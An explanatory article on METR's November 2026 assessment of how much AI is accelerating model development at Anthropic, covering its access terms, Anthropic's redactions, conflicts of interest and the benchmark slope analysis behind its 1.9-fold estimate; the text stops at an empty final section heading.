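# METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic

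## The assessment, the organisations and the basic concepts

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how far artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up AI research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It published the assessment on 5 November 2026, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

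### METR and Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California. It began as a team inside another research nonprofit and became independent in December 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR is best known for a chart that compares AI models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human programmer needs for the same task. METR calls this length a model's time horizon, and usually reports it for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025.

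METR is funded by donations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units of text used to meter model use). On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. METR therefore earns nothing from a favourable result, but it can study only what a company agrees to show it.

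Anthropic, based in San Francisco, is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. It invited METR to carry out the assessment while it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which it did in November 2026.

The question attracts interest because AI models now do part of the work of making better AI models. If the better models then do that work faster, this feedback loop can keep speeding up progress, leaving less time to test each model, fix its faults and write laws about it. In Anthropic's mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI able to build its own successors could bring enormous good in science and health care, but could also raise the risk that people lose control of it. Outsiders have had little evidence for checking such statements. Most of what the public knows about AI and its dangers comes from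 the AI companies, as Chan and Huamani point out, and President Trump's administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves.

### How developers build a model

A model such as Claude is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Developers set those values in two main stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the values slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. The resulting network has a great deal of knowledge but little practice in carrying out tasks. It gets that practice in the second stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as fixing a bug, then a program or a person scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the values to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

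METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can check. Repaired code is easy to score when a computer can run it to test whether it works, but a decision is hard to score when nobody can tell for months whether it was a good one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has brought gains in coding and mathematics, but that developers struggle to apply it to tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

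A large training run takes a lot of preparation, which Anthropic divides into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. A typical experiment trains a small model with one change, such as a different mix of data, and compares it with an otherwise identical model. A change that helps the small model goes into the next large run if it still helps at that scale. Experiments need the same scarce chips as large runs, so researchers with more ideas than computing time have to wait.

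### Training compute, methods and effective compute

A new model can beat the last one because the developer used more training compute (the calculation done to train the model) or better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two in a single quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers that researchers have found so far. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same result as multiplying training compute by a given amount. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

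If a developer finds a training recipe that reaches last year's test scores with a third of last year's compute, that recipe has a compute multiplier of 3. If the developer also triples its training compute, the new model has 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute of the old one. It should perform about as well as a model trained with the old recipe and nine times the old compute.

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so doubling the pace of progress means squaring the yearly growth factor. Suppose a developer's effective compute used to grow ninefold a year. At twice the pace, it would grow ninefold every six months, or 81-fold a year. If training compute still only tripled each year, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of improvements at the old rate of threefold a year. Cotra similarly estimates that doubling overall progress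 through methods alone would require compute multipliers to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, counts data as a third input, alongside compute and research work. Linch also argues that the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

### Faster coding, faster research, faster progress and self-improvement

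Figures of 8, 4 and 2 all circulate as measures of how much AI has sped up Anthropic. They measure different things.

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality. Faster coding also speeds up only part of a project. If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

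The figure of 4 is an estimate of uplift, or how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Even an accurate fourfold gain in researchers' output would not speed up model progress by the same factor, because researchers still need compute for their experiments and the easiest discoveries come first.

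METR's factor of 2 is the speed-up in capabilities progress, the rate at which a developer's best models improve. More chips, more staff or a good idea that people had can raise this rate without help from AI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a plausible example of such an idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, looked for an acceleration in AI progress. One of the trends it fitted gave reasoning models their own level and slope, so that their arrival could account for a change of pace. METR therefore had to establish whether progress had sped up and how much of the change came from AI. Both are needed to work out the AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which models improve faster *because* AI helps to develop them. If some of the doubling has other causes, that factor is a little under two.

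Recursive self-improvement is a further step, in which AI systems design and build their successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic says in its essay that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Other writers use the term more loosely. Linch says the world is already in the "early-to-middle stages" of it, because current AI speeds up the training of later AI. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, the full version may be less than a year away. The strict sense seems more useful here, because a company could double its pace while people still chose every research direction.

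An intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. A doubling of the pace does not necessarily lead to one. If each improvement takes much more work to find than the last, the extra speed may only offset the added work, and the pace may level off.

### The Claude models

Anthropic releases Claude models in families and numbers each generation. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet is in the middle, and Opus was the top of the range until 2026. Mythos, which first appeared as Mythos Preview in spring 2026, ranks above Opus, and Fable is also at the upper end. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is the strongest Claude model open to the general public.

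Anthropic's staff work with models the public does not have. They used Mythos Preview before its release, and the company's charts of staff output mark the start of internal access separately from the release date. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with far more computing power than customers can, so that the same model gets more done inside the company than outside.

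The unreleased models also matter for the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks that including them defeats the case for a single jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he concedes that the case can be made from the public models alone. METR had the unreleased models' scores, which are a large part of what an inside assessment could add to the public record.

### What METR found

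METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to both Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Benchmark scores gave a ratio of 1.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed when it began in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions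 to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some accounts, including Cotra's, shorten the earlier period to the twelve months before October 2025. This matters because a ratio depends on its baseline as much as on the recent pace, and METR names an unusually slow earlier period as one way its estimate could mislead.

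### The sequence of events in 2026

- Middle of the year: Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, with its internal figures on code and staff output.
- August: Anthropic published a risk report that covered its models as of 15 July. The public version acknowledged a significant speedup of the company's research from AI, though one that fell short of doubling it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version, which METR read, was less sure and put its central estimate just below two.
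- 12 August to 29 October: METR's team studied Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. In the middle of this period, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models.
- First days of November: in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, the point in its safety policy at which it judges that AI has dramatically accelerated progress.
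- 5 November: the assessment appeared, and with it METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- 20 November: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's tests of models that anyone can use. They had extended METR's older set of tasks with much longer ones and with open-ended ones that call for judgment, such as designing a new evaluation for METR's own researchers to score.

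## What METR was shown and what Anthropic redacted

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study for eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. They spent part of that time on the fifteen or so interviews and much of the rest on Anthropic's internal data.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's metrics. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Bot Mutiny adds figures on AI use and headcount. The headcount figures bear on how much of the speedup could have come from hiring. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Models that Anthropic never released have no launch date, so these internal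 dates place them on the same timeline as the public models.

METR called the access "unprecedented". According to Brinsa, it went beyond what METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. It worked from Anthropic's records, so any mistake in how Anthropic ran or recorded a benchmark could have carried over into METR's estimate. METR does test some models itself, and its *Updates* page lists a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, whose summary METR published in September while this study was under way.

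### The terms

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text without METR's consent. METR could then disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR traces this right to its 14 October 2026 statement of its approach to risk assessment. Without the right, readers could not tell whether the published text was missing its main evidence.

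*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the company's August risk report for METR, using only the internal version. The terms of that earlier review favoured Anthropic more, since the company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. In the acceleration study, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The difference is probably due more to the subject than to the contract, because evidence of how fast a company's methods are improving also reveals something about its trade secrets.

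Anthropic also keeps its right to redact under a wider arrangement that it announced on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team will have access like that of employees and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

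### The missing evidence

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR says the table and the notes in its text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Bot Mutiny's summary of the table lists four kinds of withheld evidence: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

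The intermediate measures presumably fall between the staff's use of AI and a finished model's benchmark scores. The metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning would fit that description. Such measures could show which parts of model-building had sped up. The published text gives no acceleration figures for the separate stages of training or estimates of AI's share in each.

The most serious loss for outside readers is probably the estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods. If readers knew how fast Anthropic's compute multipliers and training compute had grown before and after October 2025, they could calculate the growth in effective compute for both periods. That would give them a second estimate of the speedup that didn't depend on the benchmark trend. Without it, the benchmark trend is the main number they can examine.

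Readers can see METR's conclusion that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details that would show how close any particular shortage, such as a shortage of chips, is to slowing the work. Mowshowitz, who largely accepts METR's findings, especially regrets this redaction.

The forecasts were of a future model's metrics. If METR had been allowed to publish them, anyone could have compared them with the model's actual results once it existed, and learned something about how well Anthropic understands its own pace of progress.

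METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR's wording supports only a weaker claim, since the most informative evidence available can still leave a question open.

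### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended them on X after the assessment appeared. In a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

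METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

This is a good reason to redact some of the evidence. A competitor that learned which training recipe had a compute multiplier of 3 could copy the recipe, and one that learned where Anthropic's work gets stuck could plan around the same obstacle. It is a weaker reason to redact summary figures. A competitor that saw a single ratio comparing the pace of algorithmic progress before and after October 2025 would learn how much Anthropic had gained, but very little about how. Anthropic might answer that competitors could infer from the size of the gain alone that a line of work is productive.

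Secrecy about methods may keep an industry-wide race from speeding up, and it certainly protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Either motive would lead the company to redact the same passages, so an outsider cannot tell which one was behind a given redaction.

### A dropped check and the conflicts of interest

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, so Anthropic was not hiding a finding, but the split remains unverified. The split also matters to the main question, because a company that moved compute from safety research to capabilities research could improve its models faster without any help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this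 may not rule out such a shift as a cause, because experiments use compute too.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. That is a sensible remedy, but in a small team each person's judgment can strongly influence the result, and reviewers catch errors more easily than bias.

Money looks like a smaller worry than access. METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data, and it hardly needs them, since its list of updates records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Access is harder to replace because nobody else can supply Anthropic's internal data. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

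In September, before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that the two organisations are too close socially. On the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the legal standard of independence for auditors. Anthropic's published criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially.

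Anthropic ended one line of inquiry on its own, and that dropped check supports the point about revocable authority. The charge of closeness is less convincing, because METR then published a companion review in which it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed a warning threshold, even though it needs the company's goodwill.

### How much trust a redacted verdict deserves

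Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) proposed a standard for such studies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing for herself and not for METR. She argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view on hard scientific questions, without having to trust the evaluator's judgment calls. She adds that open evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property make full openness impossible, but she cites METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as coming close. She says a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can.

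Readers of the Anthropic assessment have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. If the evidence had been a few unambiguous numbers, readers would only have had to trust METR to report them honestly. Cotra wanted to make it unnecessary to trust an evaluator's judgment in this way. Anthropic also controlled the evidence, since it decided which requests to grant and then what METR could publish.

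Most of METR's team accepted the central estimate that the pace of development had doubled, but some did not. They had all worked on the same study and seen far more evidence than any outsider, so their disagreement is one of the few public signs of how ambiguous the hidden material is. It suggests that METR's wide range, from 1.3 to 3, reflects differences of judgment as well as gaps in the data. Because the evidence is unpublished, readers can only treat the figure of 2 as a majority opinion and cannot weigh the minority's reasons, which might have persuaded some of them. METR disclosed the split even though a single agreed number would have looked more authoritative.

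The published benchmark figure is 1.9, so the hidden evidence probably did not move METR's central estimate far. Even without that evidence, a reader would have grounds for thinking that progress had sped up, though a cautious reader might have settled on a lower number, since other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark scores give less. Readers have to rely more on trust in METR for its views on AI's share of the speedup and on future bottlenecks, where the public evidence is thinner.

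METR also seems to have changed its mind. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they set out to find it. But METR had some incentive to find it, because it raised its new money partly to track recursive self-improvement, and that work looks more urgent if AI is speeding up its own development.

Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote to a British House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement supports the conclusions less than it might seem to, because Anthropic has reasons to welcome them. A doubled pace of improvement is attractive to investors, and it supports Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But the finding is also awkward for Anthropic, which said publicly in August that the speedup was still less than twofold.

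A second reader with full access could check METR's judgment without publishing any secrets. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. In Britain, Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has already asked for it. White refused by letter, saying that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

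Byrne replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing such material, but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument about confidentiality seems hard to rebut in principle, since Anthropic has already shown METR the evidence confidentially, but every further copy adds to the risk of a leak. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Byrne asked for the unredacted report by 11 December.

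## Benchmark evidence: how METR measured a 1.9-fold speedup

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from a chart that plots a capability score for each Claude model against time. Each score combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. METR fitted one straight line to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores since then, and the later line rises 1.9 times as steeply.

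No single benchmark could cover the whole period. The newest models get nearly everything right on tests from early 2024, and almost every model from that time would have failed a test hard enough to challenge the models of late 2026. Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine tests of different difficulty into one scale. METR used Anthropic's version, the AECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models.

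### How the index turns test results into one score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They assign each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve's steepness, α, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

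Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 2. A model whose capability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and three further gains of half a unit bring the score to 88%, 95% and 98%. Equal gains in capability add fewer points as the score approaches 100%. The index reverses this calculation to estimate capability from scores, so a rise from 95% to 98% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%.

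A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses from the scores, because nobody can observe them directly. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, predicts all the scores, and adjusts the numbers together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The models did not all have to take the same tests. If an old model and a recent one have no test in common, a third model that shares tests with both can link them.

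The units are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, nor does doubling them all and halving the steepnesses. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The published ECI uses another scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. The zero point has no meaning, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130. Slopes and differences between scores are meaningful, and the ratio of two slopes is more useful still because it is the same in any units.

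Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a test of image understanding. But the single number predicted most scores fairly well, and it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A steady rise on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the best models, time horizons double every four or five months.

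### Anthropic's version, and how METR dated the models

The AECI applies the same kind of method to a larger collection of results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Because the internal and public results overlap little, a score of 155 on the AECI may not mean the same thing as a 155 on the ECI. Comparing Claude models with one another on the AECI avoids this problem.

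METR also had to date each model. For unreleased models, it used the date when most staff got access, so launch decisions don't affect the measurement. Anthropic may hold back a finished model for safety tests or commercial reasons, and if those delays grew or shrank, launch dates would make progress look slower or faster than it was. The internal date also suits a study of whether AI speeds up AI research, because a model cannot help researchers before they have it.

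Internal dates can mislead if they are mixed with launch dates. If older models were plotted by launch date and newer ones by their earlier internal dates, the newer models would sit too far to the left on the chart, and progress would seem to speed up at the point where the dates switched.

### Fitting two slopes

In its simplest form, the fit joins two straight lines at a chosen date, the break:

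score = a + b × (time) + d × (time since the break, or 0 before it).

The score rises by b points a year before the break and by b + d points a year after it. The slope ratio is (b + d) / b, and a ratio of 1 means no change of pace.

Anthropic published fits of this kind before METR did, in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. A system card describes a new model and the tests run on it. With the break at Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, the AECI rose by 15.5 points per year before the break and 28.8 points per year after it. The new pace was 1.86 times the old one, so a year brought as much improvement as about 22 months had before.

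The same slopes can convert a jump in score into time. On the card's chart, Mythos Preview is roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6. At 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months (8 / 15.5 = 0.52 years), but Anthropic announced the two models only two months apart.

Anthropic also reported the result of placing the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The earlier slope barely changed, at 15.7 points a year, but the later slope rose to 67.4, for a ratio of 4.28. Mythos Preview largely determined the later line because so few models came after that break. This is a good reason to distrust any slope ratio based on a few months of data.

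Numbers from different versions of the index are not comparable. The next system card, for Opus 4.7, gave the trend up to Opus 4.6 as 13.6 points a year. Dividing 28.8 from one card by 13.6 from the other would give a ratio of 2.1, which neither card supports.

### The main estimate and its margin of error

METR had about six months more data than the Mythos Preview card, including scores for newer internal models. Its later line rises by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. A ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. In METR's terms, as Bot Mutiny reports them, Anthropic made roughly two years of past progress in one year. This describes how much the models improved and does not mean that Anthropic built each one in half the time.

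The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. A developer finishes only a few major models a year, so dropping one from the fit, or adding an early version of another, can noticeably change the slope.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed within a benchmark, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR judged that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

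The shape of the curve matters this much because it determines how much capability separates high scores. On the logistic curve, rising from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as large a gain in capability as rising from 50% to 55%. On the bell-curve version of the same model, in which a benchmark has fewer extremely hard tasks, it takes 2.9 times as large a gain. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle, so results there do little to show which is right. The newest models score near the top of many tests, where the curves differ, so the choice of curve affects the later slope much more than the earlier one.

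METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Saturation adds noise, since the difference between 95% and 98% on a 100-question test is only three questions but counts as a large gain in the index. It can also hide progress. Ho and colleagues point out that some benchmarks contain many errors, which limit the score a model can reach. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores about 97%, and improvement beyond that point doesn't show up in the score.

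Adding harder tests helps, but Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them. The first model to score respectably on such a test may look more capable than it is, until other models catch up and the estimated difficulty falls.

### Other developers and a slow baseline

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's scores from shortly before October 2025 may be too low, which would flatten the earlier trend line and exaggerate the change. The true speedup would then be nearer 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores overstate what their models can do, and the figure from Anthropic's models alone is the better estimate.

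Another possible explanation is that progress was already fast during METR's baseline period, which would make the ratio smaller. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public ECI began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so for the industry as a whole it falls almost entirely within this faster period.

Anthropic's speedup seems to have come later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and still runs, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by breaking down the public scores by company. The 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show a similar one, of about twofold, in late 2025. This later change appears in the ordinary ECI, without any unreleased models or internal benchmarks. This supports METR's measurement by showing that the faster pace is not just a product of Anthropic's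 private tests.

It also makes the finding less dramatic. OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace of improvement once, about a year apart. The best models in the industry did not double their pace twice, which would have left them improving four times as fast as before 2024. In both cases, nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the large-scale training of reasoning models.

The trend in the industry's best score can also speed up or slow down when a different company takes the lead. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year and made up a growing share of the total, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold.

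If Anthropic had only caught up with a pace that OpenAI had already reached, the ratio for all developers should be just above 1. METR's ratio of 1.4 is weak evidence that the leading edge of the industry has sped up again, since changes in the analysis can move METR's main estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

An unusually slow baseline would make the speedup look bigger. The later slope of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the earlier slope of 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year and the company had a poor stretch before October 2025, the ratio relative to that normal pace would be 1.45. The later slope would be 29 points a year in either case.

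### A single jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in the middle of the period METR measured. A larger model can score higher because of its size alone, and a company makes that particular gain only once. Anthropic's scores may therefore have jumped in spring 2026 and otherwise kept rising at the old pace.

A jump of this kind could produce a large slope ratio alone. Suppose the AECI kept rising at 15.5 points a year from October 2025 to October 2026, plus a single jump of 8 points in April. The total gain would be 23.5 points, about 1.5 times the old yearly gain, and an analyst who fitted only slopes would report a speedup even though the underlying pace had not changed. If there was only a jump, the forecast for the next year would be another 15.5 points, while at the steeper slope it would be nearly 29.

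In April the evidence favoured a jump. The Opus 4.7 system card put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a smaller model, was only 1.0 point above the trend, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error. But Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for that model to have helped much with its development. The Opus 4.7 score therefore could not show what would happen once researchers had used Mythos for several months.

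The later slope ratios are harder to explain by a jump alone. In the example above, the gain since October would have averaged about twice the old rate right after the jump, then fallen to about 1.5 times by October 2026 as more months passed at the old pace. Anthropic's actual ratio was 1.86 in April. Mowshowitz reports that it was about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, and that the September card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 or more. METR then measured 1.9 with the newest internal models included. These figures come from different versions of the index, so small differences between them mean little, but they do not show the steady fall that a single jump would have caused.

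Much of the evidence on whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly comes from the internal models, because they extend the record after Mythos Preview. If there had been only a one-time jump, models from the following six months should have gained about 8 points, compared with more than 14 at the faster pace. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in trend more plausible than a one-time jump.

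A jump and a steeper slope could also have happened together. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, including without trend lines, with only the public models and with only one model family. The scores fitted quite well with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, Anthropic is still improving its models faster than it used to, but METR's single steeper line includes a one-time gain in the yearly rate.

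The timing fits this combined account poorly if Mythos itself caused the steeper slope. Researchers need time to learn to use a much better model, and training its successor takes months, so dprkay would expect a delay between Mythos's arrival and any effect on later scores. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69. The change of pace may instead have begun earlier, with Opus 4.5, as METR's choice of October 2025 also suggests.

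When dprkay looked at the Opus models alone, leaving out the larger Mythos models, the recent Opus line rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. A jump in model size cannot directly explain faster progress within the Opus family. It may explain some of it indirectly, because developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The Opus models could then have been catching up with Mythos over the summer. They cannot keep rising faster than the Mythos models for long without overtaking them, so one of the two slopes has to change. But dprkay regards catching up as only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are already close to the Mythos line.

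It is also unclear why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One possibility dprkay raises is that Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the long-run trend would predict, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. That would make METR's statement about compute compatible with a jump between the two families.

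The change may have been gradual. Epoch AI has compared straight lines and two-line fits with several smooth curves, including a quadratic and an exponential. If progress speeds up smoothly, a two-line fit still gives a ratio above 1, but that ratio averages over the whole later period and so understates the latest pace. A gradual speedup is close to dprkay's best guess, which is that Anthropic improved its models about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

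On balance, a jump alone now looks unlikely. It is much less clear whether the continuing pace is 1.6 or 1.9 times the old one, and data from a few more models would help settle that.

### Few models, and tests that may not match the work

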